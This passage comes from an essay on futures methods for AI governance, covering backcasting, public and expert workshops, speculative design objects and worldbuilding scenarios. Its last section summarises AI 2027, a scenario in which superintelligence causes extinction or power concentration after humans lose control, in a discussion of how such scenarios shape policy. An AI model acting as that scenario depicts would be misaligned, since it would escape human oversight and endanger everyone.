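Like the ministry's hopeful story about schools, the plan is fragile. If each of its six steps has an 80% chance of succeeding, the whole plan has about a 26% chance. The agency can improve the odds by finding steps it could do without. For instance, it might train some reviewers before the law passes and let them use whatever powers officials already have.

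### The Global AI Dialogues

Members of the public went through a similar sequence in the Global AI Dialogues, which researchers at the Technical University of Munich organised with local partners. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) reports that 284 people took part in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia between July and December 2024. Each participant discussed either generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, or facial processing, such as face recognition. The fullest account, *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025), puts the total at 288 and analyses the generative AI sessions in Nigeria, Japan and Germany, which involved 76 people in 14 groups.

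The organisers of those sessions advertised through university mailing lists, posters and LinkedIn, and in Germany also through neighbourhood centres and representatives of older residents. They chose participants partly at random from the people who registered, while aiming for a mix of genders, ages and levels of knowledge about AI in each group. They paid everyone who came, for example €50 for six hours in Germany.

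Participants received a briefing in advance. On the day, they heard short talks, filled in surveys and split into groups of four to seven, each with a trained facilitator. The groups first used a chatbot to write a greeting card about their city and an image generator to illustrate it. The facilitators then showed them news stories about AI in education, public services and the arts. One of the Nigerian stories described a New York City chatbot that had wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Each group picked a topic that came with a question, such as what would happen if personal AI learning companions became standard in education.

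The groups mapped the consequences on a kind of futures wheel. When ideas began to run out, the facilitators handed out cards about known risks. Each person had three or four votes for the consequences most worth discussing, and the group rated the chosen ones by likelihood and severity.

Then the group agreed on an aim and filled in a stakeholder map, which Hohendanner and colleagues adapted from a method for analysing stories. It had spaces for the aim, the people who would benefit, those responsible for reaching it, the actions they should take, the obstacles, the motives of those responsible, and anyone who might lose out. For the last step, backcasting, the group described a future in which it had achieved its aim and looked for events that could have led there, using cards that suggested a new law, an invention, action by citizens or an incident.

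The incident card is a good idea. In the benefits plan, parliament passes a law because a trial went well, but it might be more likely to act after a newspaper finds three thousand disabled people whose payments the software stopped by mistake. An agency with a draft law ready could use the scandal to help get it passed.

Ten of the 14 groups chose education, including all five in Nigeria. Every group included generative AI in its desirable future, although the worksheet said this was optional. They mostly wanted it to widen access to things such as knowledge, public services or, for one German group, making and enjoying art. Nigerian participants talked about the cost of AI tools and poor internet connections, and Japanese participants about inequality between those who can use AI and those who cannot. Groups in all three countries proposed lessons in using AI, better infrastructure, regulation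 and support for innovation. One Nigerian group made a proposal specific enough to act on, a new department within the education ministry to draft rules for AI in schools.

All the groups held government responsible for carrying out such measures. Yet 93% of the Nigerian participants said they trusted their government very little or not at all. Asked whom they trusted most to make AI safe, 72% of the Nigerian participants chose the companies that develop it, while German and Japanese participants preferred an international safety institute run by experts.

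People who discussed facial processing expected it to bring safety and convenience, but they were warier of it than people were of generative AI, especially in India and Germany. Depending on the country, 75% to 100% of them thought facial processing could be part of a desirable future, compared with 96% to 100% for generative AI. Their proposals included limits on the use of facial processing, ways to opt out, and monitoring.

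Ullstein and colleagues also report that 93% of respondents asked about generative AI and 96% of those asked about facial processing wanted legally binding rules, in some cases together with voluntary measures. These figures are very high, but they come from volunteers at the end of a long discussion.

Because participants volunteered, the groups were probably friendlier to AI than the general public. In the three countries that Hohendanner and colleagues analyse, participants' average attitudes to AI were around four on a five-point scale before the discussions began, most had already used AI to generate text, and 54 of the 76 had a bachelor's degree. Someone who wants nothing to do with AI is unlikely to spend a day discussing it. The effect on support for regulation is harder to guess. People who volunteer for public discussions may have more faith in public action than most people do,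 while AI enthusiasts may worry that rules will slow AI development.

The organisers' materials could also have influenced people in both directions. The what-if questions assumed that AI was already established, which makes a future without it harder to imagine. The risk cards reminded people of harms, and one backcasting card had a direct question about whether a new law or regulation could play a major role. The organisers asked about regulation only after people had seen these materials, so the survey cannot show how many wanted binding rules when they arrived. The organisers could find this out by also asking at the start and by leaving the cards out for half the groups.

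"Binding rules" also covers very different wishes. In Japan, 73% of participants chose a combination of binding and voluntary measures, but in discussion participants asked the government for standard guidelines on AI education rather than regulations. A legislator can conclude that hardly any participants objected to having some law on AI. The percentages don't show what that law should require, and the worksheets are a better source for that. Hohendanner and colleagues do not claim that their participants represent their countries.

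### Two panels of experts

Experts have also used backcasting for AI, with more time and technical knowledge. In the summer of 2022, sixteen Hungarian experts from business, universities and civil society imagined an ideal future for 2060 and the steps towards it, according to Corvinus University in Budapest. Köves and colleagues describe two one-day workshops. In the first, the experts wrote headlines from the future, which the researchers combined into a single vision. In the second, the experts set goals in four areas and chose steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025.

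The experts' desirable future has self-organising communities, open-source AI under human oversight, and less activity motivated by profit. AI use stays within the planet's limits, and society rewards useful work that is now unpaid. The researchers mapped how these elements affect one another and found individual well-being at the centre, influenced by ten other factors. At the end, the experts remarked that they had put human purposes first and hardly discussed the technology itself. The exercise took place a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the date of its first milestone has now passed.

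In 2025, CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, ran a very different exercise, described in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025). In a two-day workshop, 21 experts, six of them from CEPS, looked ahead to 2045. They first developed eight scenarios, four about world politics and research and four about AI progress and work. They voted on which scenarios to combine, and the organisers then prepared two futures for the second day. In one, companies lead research, AI improves very fast and replaces many workers, and countries coordinate their rules. In the other, governments lead, progress is slow, AI mostly assists workers, and countries go their own way.

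Aires Gomes and colleagues state that the experts "were not working with a desired future". Each group had to find policies that would give Europe a strong AI sector in the future it was assigned, whether or not that future was desirable. This departs from Robinson's idea, and the participants found it difficult. In the fast future, they could not agree on how an economy would work if AI made production almost free while a few firms owned the AI. They kept returning to a universal basic income without settling who would pay for it or run it.

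The Hungarian panel could choose any goal and faced few constraints, while the CEPS panel had little say over its goal and faced severe constraints. Those constraints were useful because they led the group working on the fast future to sort its proposals by difficulty. It rated tax incentives for retraining as fairly easy, worker representation across professions as harder, and sharing the gains from higher productivity as a hard, long-term goal. Existing institutions were often least able to carry out the policies that seemed most necessary. A government would learn more from this list than from the Hungarian vision, though it would still need to ask people which future they preferred.

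The money for the CEPS exercise probably came from Google. Aires Gomes and colleagues name no funder, but the words "Google Foundation" appear without explanation on the web page for the wider project, CEPS's *European Ecosystem of Excellence in AI*. In November 2023, Google's *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe* (Walker, 2023) announced that CEPS would be among the first European recipients of a €5 million fund from Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. CEPS began the project two months later, according to its *Final Conference* (2025). None of these documents links the grant to the workshop itself. The experts discussed windfall taxes and the concentrated ownership of AI, so there is no obvious sign that a sponsor steered them. Even so, a report on whether companies or governments should direct AI research ought to name its funder.

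### Testing the plans

Many backcasts start from a goal so vague that any outcome could count as reaching it. One Nigerian group in the dialogues wanted simpler learning and "reducing complexity in learning", which are nearly the same aim. The Hungarian experts hoped people would become "human beings rather than human doings". Loose wording makes it easy to agree, as it did in the workshop on openness in AI. If the benefits planners had to define "quickly", the most informative part of the meeting would be the unpleasant argument that followed, in which the agency might ask for a month and the claimants for two days.

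A precise plan can still include steps that nobody is bound to take. Listing parliament in a table, for example, does not commit its members to act. The dialogue groups had the same problem when they assigned most of the work to governments that had made them no promises. In the benefits example, the head of the agency could commit to the steps for 2027 and 2028 at the workshop, if she is invited. She cannot bind the finance minister of 2033, although a law or a long-term budget would make it harder for that minister to back out. It makes sense to assign as many of the early steps as possible to people at the workshop.

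What counts as a desirable future also depends on who is asked. Most of the Hungarian experts thought the profit motive should lose its dominance, a political position that voters might well reject. All but one of the experts were men, and all were White. Köves and colleagues acknowledge this as a substantial limitation, but they also recommend that policymakers draw on experts' visions of a good future. Expertise in AI is a good reason to trust someone on what the technology can do, though it gives them no special authority on how other people should live.

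Hohendanner and colleagues added a space to their stakeholder map for people who might lose out, which partly solves this problem. In the benefits example, planners might use it to list people waiting for a first decision, who will wait longer if the agency moves its best staff to reviews. But the planners would only be guessing what those people think until they asked them.

Faster AI progress could spoil even a good plan. Participants in the CEPS workshop argued about whether democracies could redistribute income as quickly as automation removed jobs. Some cited the New Deal as evidence that governments can move fast, while others doubted that institutions tied to elections could keep up.

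The benefits plan could also fail simply because there are more requests for review than expected. If one in ten of the 200,000 people refused each year asks for a review, and each reviewer handles 800 cases a year, the agency needs 25 reviewers. But if people's AI assistants start requesting reviews automatically and the share rises to eight in ten, the agency will need 200, and the cost estimate parliament received from the 2029 trial will be too low.

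Progress in AI might also change what people want. By 2033, an AI reviewer could be better than a person at spotting wrong refusals, and could review them without a wait. Some claimants would prefer it, while others would still want a person who is accountable for the decision. The planners of 2026 did not need to choose between accuracy and accountability, because they expected a human reviewer to provide both.

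Nobody should treat a backcast as final. Köves and colleagues suggest repeating such exercises regularly and using the results in policy. The benefits planners could meet every two years, and sooner if requests for review doubled. They could then add reviewers or reorder the steps without giving up the goal, which answers much of the objection about speed.

Backcasting works less well when the goal is open to revision. An agency that is going to miss its two-day target can change it to ten days and claim that ten was always more realistic. The planners should publish the old target next to the new one, explain the change, and include claimants in the decision.

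Revision also comes too late for steps that are hard to undo. If the agency dismisses its experienced caseworkers in 2029 because the software is doing well, the planners who meet in 2030 may decide they need those caseworkers as reviewers, but most will have other jobs by then. The plan should therefore also list things the agency must not do, such as let the number of staff who can decide claims without the software fall below two hundred.

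## Speculative design and design fiction

Speculative designers start with daily life in an imagined future. They make things that would be ordinary there but seem odd enough today to prompt debate. A backcast, by contrast, can list every law and contract between now and 2036 and still give people little idea of what life would be like by then.

### Objects that belong to a story

Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby pioneered speculative design at the Royal College of Art in London and described it in *Speculative Everything* (2013). They object to the idea that design exists to serve industry. They contrast ordinary design, which solves problems and leads to production, with critical design, which finds problems and leads to debate. They let the audience decide which future would be preferable.

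Design fiction developed alongside speculative design. The novelist Bruce Sterling coined the term in 2005, and the designer Julian Bleecker established the practice with an essay in 2009. *Unpacking Cultural Perceptions of Future Elder Care through Design Fiction* (2022) quotes Sterling's definition, "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". "Diegetic" describes things that exist inside a story, such as music that the characters in a film can hear. *Speculative Design and the Future of an Ageing Population* (Voss, Revell and Pickard, 2015) gives the example of the gesture-controlled computer in the film *Minority Report*. Audiences could see what using one might be like, although nobody could buy one.

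Joseph Lindley and Paul Coulton (2015) proposed that a design fiction creates a story world, contains a prototype of something within that world, and does this to make room for discussion. The third condition rules out much advertising. A company's film about a happy family and its household robot has a story world and a prototype, but the company wants to attract customers or investors, and debate about the robot would not help it do that. Working designers move fairly easily from encouraging discussion to persuasion. In a plan for design fictions about AI, Bleecker's studio, Near Future Laboratory (2025), offers "a kind of non-traditional comms facility" for reaching wider audiences, and people who run communications usually want the audience to agree with them.

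Stuart Candy and Jake Dunagan immerse people in imagined futures, an approach they call experiential futures. In 2006, they staged four scenes for 600 people as part of a project on Hawaii in 2050, which the state legislature had commissioned. According to Voss and colleagues, the audience played members of the future society at a debate between candidates for governor, a citizenship ceremony for climate refugees, an environmental workshop and a business pitch. Afterwards, 92% agreed that the experience was thought-provoking and motivated them to act. Because the question combined two claims, someone who found the experience thought-provoking but was not motivated to act might well have agreed.

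### Provocations and prototypes

A speculative object can look exactly like a prototype, but its makers want to learn something different from it. *Speculative Design in Spiraling Time* (Eschrich, McMullen and Sterman, 2025) summarises the design researcher James Pierce's account of this difference, in which conventional designs move towards production while speculative designs are meant to resist it.

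The team building the AI maths tutor might give pupils a mock-up to find out whether they notice the hint button, and move the button if they don't. A speculative designer might instead make a school report from 2040 that grades each child on how readily they take the tutor's advice. If a parent is furious about the report, their reaction reveals something about what they think school is for. It doesn't point to a fault for the designer to fix, because nobody intends to issue such a report.

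A prototype therefore fails if pupils can't use it, while the school report fails if parents are indifferent to it. Because the report was never a real proposal, parents' reactions are poor evidence of whether they would buy, use or vote for anything.

### Making one piece

The benefits planners noticed late that claimants' own AI assistants may start dealing with the agency, and they could use this method on that problem.

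They first pick one change: by 2036, most claimants let an assistant handle their correspondence. Next they choose an ordinary object that would exist in that future. A letter is a better choice than the assistant itself, because people would discuss whether the assistant could work. The letter might read, "Your payment will fall by a tenth from Monday. Your assistant accepted this decision for you at 3.14 a.m. You do not need to do anything."

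Designers then make the object, on cheap paper with the agency's logo and perhaps with someone's shopping list on the back. Small details matter more than designers expect. In 2015, Voss and colleagues made six pictures of British cities in 2040 for a government project on ageing, the first use of speculative design in British policymaking that they knew of. They left people out of the pictures to avoid stereotypes, but every group complained that the streets seemed empty and unfriendly, perhaps under some sinister control. Some participants also asked whether the dry weather in Manchester was a sign of climate change, but the pictures showed no rain because it is hard to draw.

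The planners now show people the letter and ask them about it. Voss and colleagues used five coloured cards to ask participants what they liked, what they disliked, how the scene made them feel, what they would change in their own lives, and what they would want companies or officials to change. The card about likes was useful because people find fault with an unfamiliar future more readily than they praise it.

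Someone records each argument and the detail that prompted it. One claimant, who has left brown envelopes unopened for years, might be relieved. Another might ask how to withdraw an acceptance she never gave. A third might ask whether the company behind the assistant also supplies the agency. Disagreements are especially worth recording. In the British workshops, a younger participant thought a block of serviced flats looked like a prison, while a retired one thought it looked like a nice place to downsize to.

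Finally, the planners extract the values and conditions people have named. One value might be that nobody should lose income without knowing about it. One condition might be that an assistant may challenge a refusal without asking, but must ask before accepting one. The planners should read these back to the participants, who may say that they miss the point. If the participants agree with them, whoever writes a model specification could use the condition even if they find the story implausible.

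In *(AI)ming For Harmony*, Chen, Seitz and colleagues ran speculative workshops in Germany and Japan about AI "teammates" that help settle human conflicts. They identified the need to specify when the AI may step in, how visible it should be, and what mandate it may have without overriding the people involved.

The letter is loaded. The time of 3.14 a.m. makes the assistant look furtive, and a pay cut makes everyone want to be consulted. The planners should write a second letter in which the assistant won the claimant an extra payment overnight, and see who still wants to be asked first. Voss and colleagues similarly presented their Manchester workshop with two versions of the same transport system, one under public control and one under private control. Participants could then say which features they liked in each, which is more informative than a verdict on a single version.

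### Four backpacks from 2040

The EU Policy Lab, the European Commission's in-house group for design and foresight, held a more elaborate session in Brussels in 2026. The lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes how participants entered a room full of disused broadcasting equipment and found four backpacks that young Europeans had supposedly left behind in 2040. They had to work out who owned the bags so that they could return them, though some said it was rude to go through other people's belongings.

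The project behind the session, EU Policy Lab's *Coming of Age 20/40*, began with a scan for early signs of change in how people become adults. It continued with workshops with 18- to 30-year-olds and a semester's work with design students. The designers developed four characters, then their belongings, and revised the characters as the objects took shape. Zane has a grandmother's unfinished cookbook, Cypher has a synthetic identity key and a voice modulator, Nova has a device for communicating with other species, and Rowan has a hand-bound journal. All four live in a Europe with weak institutions, where people delegate a great deal to AI.

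In the second half, participants talked to the characters through "orbs", small devices with a microphone, speaker and screen that ran a conversational AI. The prompts covered who these people were, what they cared about, which policies could support them and what governments could do today. The conversations soon drifted to political systems, the meaning of life and spirituality. When asked for policies, participants replied that it is hard to design them for people whose values are largely unknown.

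EU Policy Lab reported that the objects prompted better discussions than the talking AI characters did. People could work together to interpret a "sensory limitation visor" or a bar of silver soap in several ways. The characters sometimes gave such specific answers that there was little left to discuss, and some exchanges began to feel like interrogations.

The talking characters can also seem more authoritative than they are. When Cypher defends fluid identity as resistance to biometric control, an official may feel they are hearing from a citizen of 2040, but the opinion comes from designers and a language model in the 2020s. The young adults in the early workshops can only partly stand in for such citizens. They will be in their thirties and forties by 2040, and someone who turns eighteen that year is about four now, so the designers can't yet interview them as an adult. The designers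 could at least tell visitors which of a character's views came from the workshops and which they or the model made up.

It is unclear how officials were meant to use the workshop's results. The prompts asked for policies, but by its own description the project offers "sharper questions" and no ready answers. EU Policy Lab links the session to the EU's new Strategy for Intergenerational Fairness, which treats dialogue between generations as an important tool. It does not report how many officials took part, which policies anyone proposed, or who received them, and the workshop was apparently not tied to any pending decision.

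The wider project set out to do more than this. EU Policy Lab's *Futures Garden goes live* (2024) gave its aim as generating new policy ideas with citizens and policymakers. According to the design studio Normals, organisers at earlier workshops plotted people's reactions by how desirable and realistic they found each scenario, which at least left a usable record. In *Futures Garden* (2026), the Lab says such objects clearly help people think about the future and work together on it, but concrete results in policymaking remain to be explored.

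EU Policy Lab's menu of foresight methods groups speculative design with scenario building and lists backcasting among the tools for developing actions. On that view, the backpacks were only a first step. A second workshop could have taken one object, such as Cypher's identity key, and asked officials who work on digital identity whether a citizen should be allowed several legal identities, what would have to change, and by when.

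### What designers and the public imagine about AI

Speculative objects also reflect their makers' assumptions about who will control the technology. To study these assumptions, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues ran three speculative design workshops with young design professionals in Japan and Germany, then analysed the resulting objects and images (*Exploring the Reflective Space of AI Narratives Through Speculative Design*, 2023). This work preceded their Global AI Dialogues. In both countries, designers were most concerned with how much freedom people keep as AI automates more. But the Japanese projects drew on popular culture and government plans, while in the German projects, companies introduced the AI systems that changed society.

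The researchers then surveyed 174 computer science students about the results. The students mostly wrote about lost privacy, ethics, government control, surveillance and free speech, and paid more attention to what the imagined systems were for than to the AI inside them. The pictures appeared to strongly affect what students thought of the technology, though differences between Japanese and German visual styles did not seem to matter much to them.

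The three workshops were spread across two countries, so at least one country had only one, and the contrast could come from a few individuals or one facilitator. The contrast is still a useful warning, because people who imagine AI arriving by government plan will probably look to the ministry for a remedy, while those who imagine it arriving from a company may not. The strong effect of the pictures is a bigger problem for using such work as evidence of public opinion, because a better illustrator might have got different answers.

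The group that interprets design fictions can also be fairly closed. For *Generative AI and News Consumption* (2025), a Finnish design team wrote six design fictions about news and generative AI, which eight experts analysed in two four-hour workshops. Four of them had helped to design the fictions, and the team knew the other four, who had each spent two or three hours studying the fictions beforehand. This probably led to a good conversation, but the workshops included few people who might have found the fictions unconvincing.

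Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026), in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, had members of the public create stories and models themselves. They held three workshops in 2024 and 2025 on AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf. The first two had eight and six participants, including students, priests, journalists and retired people. These participants completed stories that began with waking up to find that an agent had done something extraordinary or awful. They then built agents from Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings, and described how these might help or harm a community.

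This produced 14 objects. In the third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, charities and AI research split into five groups, each with two or three of the objects. The groups placed their objects on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 according to when someone could build and deploy them, and discussed whether the objects would work and what money, skills and infrastructure they would need.

The researchers' three lessons mostly concern difficulties. Participation is hard to sustain, and because each workshop had new participants, the people who made the objects never heard the experts discuss them. Experts and the public also lack a shared vocabulary. The researchers tried to fix this with a short introduction to AI, but admit that computer scientists who choose the examples will influence people. Finally, the visions are hard to turn into systems that someone can build. The paper proposes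 feasibility studies, real prototypes and repeated feedback for each object, but does not report which of the 14 the experts thought feasible or whether anyone has started building one.

Speculative objects are hard to turn into engineering specifications. At a workshop at Freie Universität Berlin, six groups tried to make AI less opaque by building "Magic AI Machines" from craft materials. One of these, the "Looking Box", reveals how an AI works through metaphorical filters that suit different people's needs. An engineer given this as a specification would not know where to start. The wish behind it is reasonable, though, and an engineer could work with a condition such as "a patient and a doctor should each get an explanation they can check".

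Schneiders and colleagues may therefore be expecting too much from the objects. If a participant's Play-Doh agent always asks for permission before it spends money, a company can adopt that rule without building the agent. Feasibility studies suit the few objects that people want. For the rest, it would be quicker to turn what people said about the objects into requirements and take those back to the participants who made them.

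### Did polluted air change a country's energy policy?

Speculative designers have a famous story about influencing a government. Superflux's *The Future Energy Lab* (2017) describes the London studio's work for the energy ministry and the prime minister's office of the United Arab Emirates. The studio built a model city from the ministry's data and led officials and energy executives through five futures, each with its own objects, such as a souvenir model of a magnetic train from Abu Dhabi to London.

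In the TED talk *Why We Need to Imagine Different Futures*, Jain (2017), one of the studio's founders, recalls a participant who could not imagine telling his son to stop driving. Jain took the group to a device that released samples of the air they might breathe in 2030 if nobody changed their behaviour. One whiff was apparently enough to persuade them. The next day, the government announced it would invest billions in renewable energy.

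Superflux claims that the work produced "immediate, actionable insights" for the new strategy, and calls it a huge success, partly because it influenced decision-making. In a later TED interview, *How to re-spark your imagination*, Jain introduces the story by asking listeners to imagine trying to get ministers to invest in renewables.

The government's chronology makes it unlikely that the air samples changed the target. According to the UAE government's slide presentation *UAE National Energy Strategy 2050*, officials began work in 2014, modelled several scenarios and appear to have ranked them in the spring of 2016. Their index weighted energy security at 40%, affordability at 30%, sustainability at 15% and happiness, measured by electricity costs and emissions, at 15%. A scenario called "50@50" came first in every variation. In it, half of the country's generating capacity would be clean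 by 2050, and energy demand would be 40% lower than under business as usual. The government announced those same targets in January 2017.

The same slides describe the Lab as a way to "stress test" the targets and launch the strategy. The prime minister and representatives of 36 organisations attended, which suggests that the government had probably already decided on the strategy. Parts of the country were also already moving in this direction. DEWA's *Mohammed bin Rashid launches AED 50 bn Dubai Clean Energy Strategy* (2015) announced a target for Dubai of 75% clean energy by 2050, more than a year before people at the Lab smelled the simulated air of 2030.

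The $163 billion that Superflux says the government would invest in renewables is also less impressive than it sounds. Climate Change Laws of the World's *UAE Energy Strategy for 2050* (2017) treats it as funding for the whole strategy, whose energy mix for 2050 included 38% gas, 12% "clean coal" and 6% nuclear power. However, *UAE to invest $163 bn to diversify energy* (2017), a news report from the day of the announcement, describes the money much as Superflux does.

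Jain was more careful in the 2017 talk than the people who repeat the story, and told the audience, "We don't know what part our future experiences played in this decision". The Lab may have had a smaller effect, such as making utility bosses more willing to go along with targets they disliked, which would matter because their companies had to carry out the strategy. Superflux or the ministry could have checked by asking the bosses before and after the visit which targets they would support, but neither reports having done so.

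### Criticisms and replies

Most speculative design appears in galleries, where few of the people it concerns will see it. Voss and colleagues made this criticism in 2015 and added that many projects shown elsewhere reach only experts. Designers have tried other places, including a convenience store, where in 2013 the studio Extrapolation Factory put products from imagined futures on the shelves among the real ones. Customers talked about them and bought some for a few dollars. This approach gives the public access to the work, but nobody is there to record what customers say.

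Critics such as Luiza Prado also complain that designers from rich countries present conditions other people already live with as a dystopia. A fictional city in which the police scan every face and an algorithm decides who may work would be a warning to some visitors but a fairly accurate description of other visitors' lives. Designers may also leave out things they take for granted. Nigerian participants in the Global AI Dialogues, for example, did not take a good internet connection for granted.

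A related complaint is that the practice favours gloomy futures. Jain says that much of Superflux's work describes troubling futures so that people can avoid them, which is a sensible aim. But learning that claimants hate the letter from 2036 doesn't tell the agency what letter they would like to receive. Some designers now start with the futures people want. *Experiencing Utopia. A Positive Approach to Design Fiction* (2021) describes a project that invented new ways for people to depend on one another, rather than new gadgets. Hybrid Things (2025) reports a workshop where design students in Gothenburg asked what lives they wanted in 2046 before asking what part machines might play. Holding an object from a pleasant future may make that future seem more likely than it is, the same risk that Tetlock's experiment revealed for scenarios.

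The most serious criticism of speculative design is that it lacks a path to a decision, and the backpacks workshop did little to address this. Max Priebe of the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research calls the problem an "impact gap" between what foresight produces and what governments decide. EU Policy Lab's *From polycrisis to PolyFutures* (2026) summarises a talk in which Priebe argues that better methods will not close the gap, because governments set up foresight units and appoint officers without changing the rules and habits by which they make decisions. If Priebe is right, designing the backpacks better would not have helped, and the Lab would do better to find an official with a draft law before making more.

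Afrofuturist and Indigenous designers respond more fundamentally to the criticism that speculative design carries Western assumptions, because they change who does the imagining. Afrofuturists draw on the history and culture of the African diaspora to imagine futures and technologies. Eschrich and colleagues cite a toolkit by Kirsten Bray and colleagues (2022) that supports community-led design in this tradition, and a 2024 project in which Shamika Klassen and colleagues designed Afrofuturist technology with Black women, femmes and non-binary people. In both, participants developed the visions with the researchers instead of reacting to a finished object.

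Indigenous thinkers also question whether dystopia lies in the future. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte argues that Indigenous people's ancestors would have regarded the present, after colonisation, as dystopian science fiction. This view leaves little use for the "futures cone", a standard diagram in which possible futures spread out from the present and smaller cones mark the probable and preferable ones. Whyte describes a "spiraling time" in which people live alongside both their past and future relatives, and can ask what those relatives would make of today's choices. The benefits planners' table, with a date in every row, would cover only a small part of such a conversation.

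Eschrich and colleagues think this could change what counts as a successful workshop. In a 2023 study, Chris Muashekele and colleagues tried speculative design with ovaHimba communities in Namibia. Participants were sceptical of the speculation, talked across generations, and stressed their ancestors' influence on the future. Eschrich and colleagues think the researchers treated these conversations as failed speculation, when they may have been a successful kind that the method did not account for. They are reinterpreting other people's fieldwork, and they acknowledge that they are not Indigenous themselves. They leave open how far other designers should borrow the idea.

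A government could act on part of it without adopting the whole philosophy. Wales already has a commissioner who represents people not yet born. An ovaHimba elder might find that office easier to understand than the orb, because a commissioner has to answer for advice given on behalf of descendants, while nobody can hold Cypher accountable.

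## Detailed accounts of a good future with advanced AI

The letter from 2036 shows only a small part of an imagined society. Readers can't tell who passed the law on assistants, what the claimant's neighbours do all day or how the country pays for its benefits. World-builders try to answer such questions for a whole society. Novelists and scriptwriters have long done this to create settings for their stories. Since about 2022, nonprofits, researchers and the head of an AI company have done it to describe how life with advanced AI could go well.

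### Building a world

World-builders start with ground rules, which are facts that the rest of the account can't contradict. They write a timeline from the present to the chosen year, describe the institutions, and describe an ordinary day in someone's life. Then they do much of the useful work by checking that the parts are consistent with each other.

Suppose a team describes a country in 2045 with a million pupils. The team's ground rule is that AI tutors teach most subjects well. In the timeline, the country had 60,000 teachers in 2030 and then let a third retire without replacing them. A board of parents and historians now decides what the tutors may teach about the country's past. In the story of an ordinary day, a girl spends all six hours of school in a teacher-led discussion group of eight.

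The parts conflict, although each sounds fine by itself. With eight pupils each, 40,000 teachers can look after only 320,000 pupils at a time, so the average pupil would get about two hours a day with a teacher. The team has to either shorten the discussions or revise the account of 2030 to keep the teachers and find the money for them.

In a course workbook from Existential Hope, a programme of the Foresight Institute in California, students invent an institution, change a sector of the economy and explain how their society overcame a major crisis. They then name the part of their world that might be too easy, which is a good exercise because people imagining a future can assume as much money and goodwill as their story needs.

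The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* is the largest exercise of this kind. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, ran it in 2022 with prizes of up to $100,000. Entrants had to describe a world in 2045 where artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, had existed for at least five years. In that world, the United States, the EU and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, there had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looked bright.

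Entrants wrote a timeline from 2022 with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year. They also wrote two accounts of a day in someone's life, answered set questions in under 250 words each and made a short piece of art, video or music. The worlds had to be plausible, hopeful and consistent with the rules, but did not have to be the most probable. Gaps in the timeline counted against a team, and the Institute disqualified any team that filled in fewer than ten years. 144 teams from 44 countries took part. Wagner, one of the finalists, reports in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* that the Institute picked 20 finalists and invited public feedback on them.

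The winners of the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest had very different ideas about who should run the world. Mako Yass took first prize with *To Light*, in which AI developers agree on an inspection process that exposes dangers before release, and life extension creates new political divisions. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that researchers from two Cambridge centres won second prize. The seven academics' world, *Core Central*, has a single centralised AGI system, and the institute later asked on its podcast whether this would take the world beyond nation states and whether anyone wants that. *Peace Through Prophecy*, by Wagner and two others, also won a second prize. Its world has many experiments in government and closer, more powerful local communities.

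The ground rules let the teams skip some of the hardest problems. The rules required the great powers to stay at peace, so a team could do well without a convincing account of how those powers avoided a war over AI. This is reasonable in a contest meant to draw out hopeful ideas, but the Institute also called the entries "detailed roadmaps", and a roadmap needs to explain how such a war would be prevented.

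### A warning with millions of readers

The Institute ran its contest because it thought most stories about the future were dystopian. The best-known account of advanced AI since then, *AI 2027*, is also a dystopia. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research in a race with China. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, write that it ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Both outcomes result from superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

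*AI 2027* draws on trends, wargames and expert feedback, according to the project's summary, which Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a concrete scenario gives other people something to dispute and build on, and feels more pressing than an abstract argument. Such a scenario can also feel more likely than it should, for the reasons Tversky, Kahneman and Tetlock found.

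Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read the AI 2027 scenario, including the US vice president, JD Vance. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* quotes Vance telling the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Few of the workshops and speculative objects have reached such a senior official.

There is much less evidence that AI 2027 changed what the government did. When Douthat asked Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that readers broadly took the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China, although it was mainly meant to warn about losing control of AI. One interview can't establish how officials in general read the scenario, but it shows how they could take a warning against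 a race as a reason to try to win it.

Even a reader who took the scenario seriously could set it aside. Douthat told Kokotajlo that he had about two hours of dark thoughts after reading it, and then had tariffs, a new pope and children to think about.

In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what the group thinks should happen. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed to this scenario and the group's earlier one, says that people can't picture AI going well, and that politicians with other ideas should have to show that theirs would lead to an outcome at least as good.

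### Who holds power, who works and how people control the AI

Several accounts offer alternatives to Plan A. In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what powerful AI could do if everything goes right. He expects it to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, perhaps curing most diseases and doubling the human lifespan. In August 2025, the Foresight Institute launched AI Pathways, two scenarios set in 2035 that Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote with interviews and feedback from 26 contributors. In the Tool AI scenario, people use powerful systems that assist them but have limited ability to act on their own. The other scenario follows d/acc, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, *d/acc*, 2025). Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded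 the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants technologists to speed up inventions that help people defend themselves more than inventions that help them attack.

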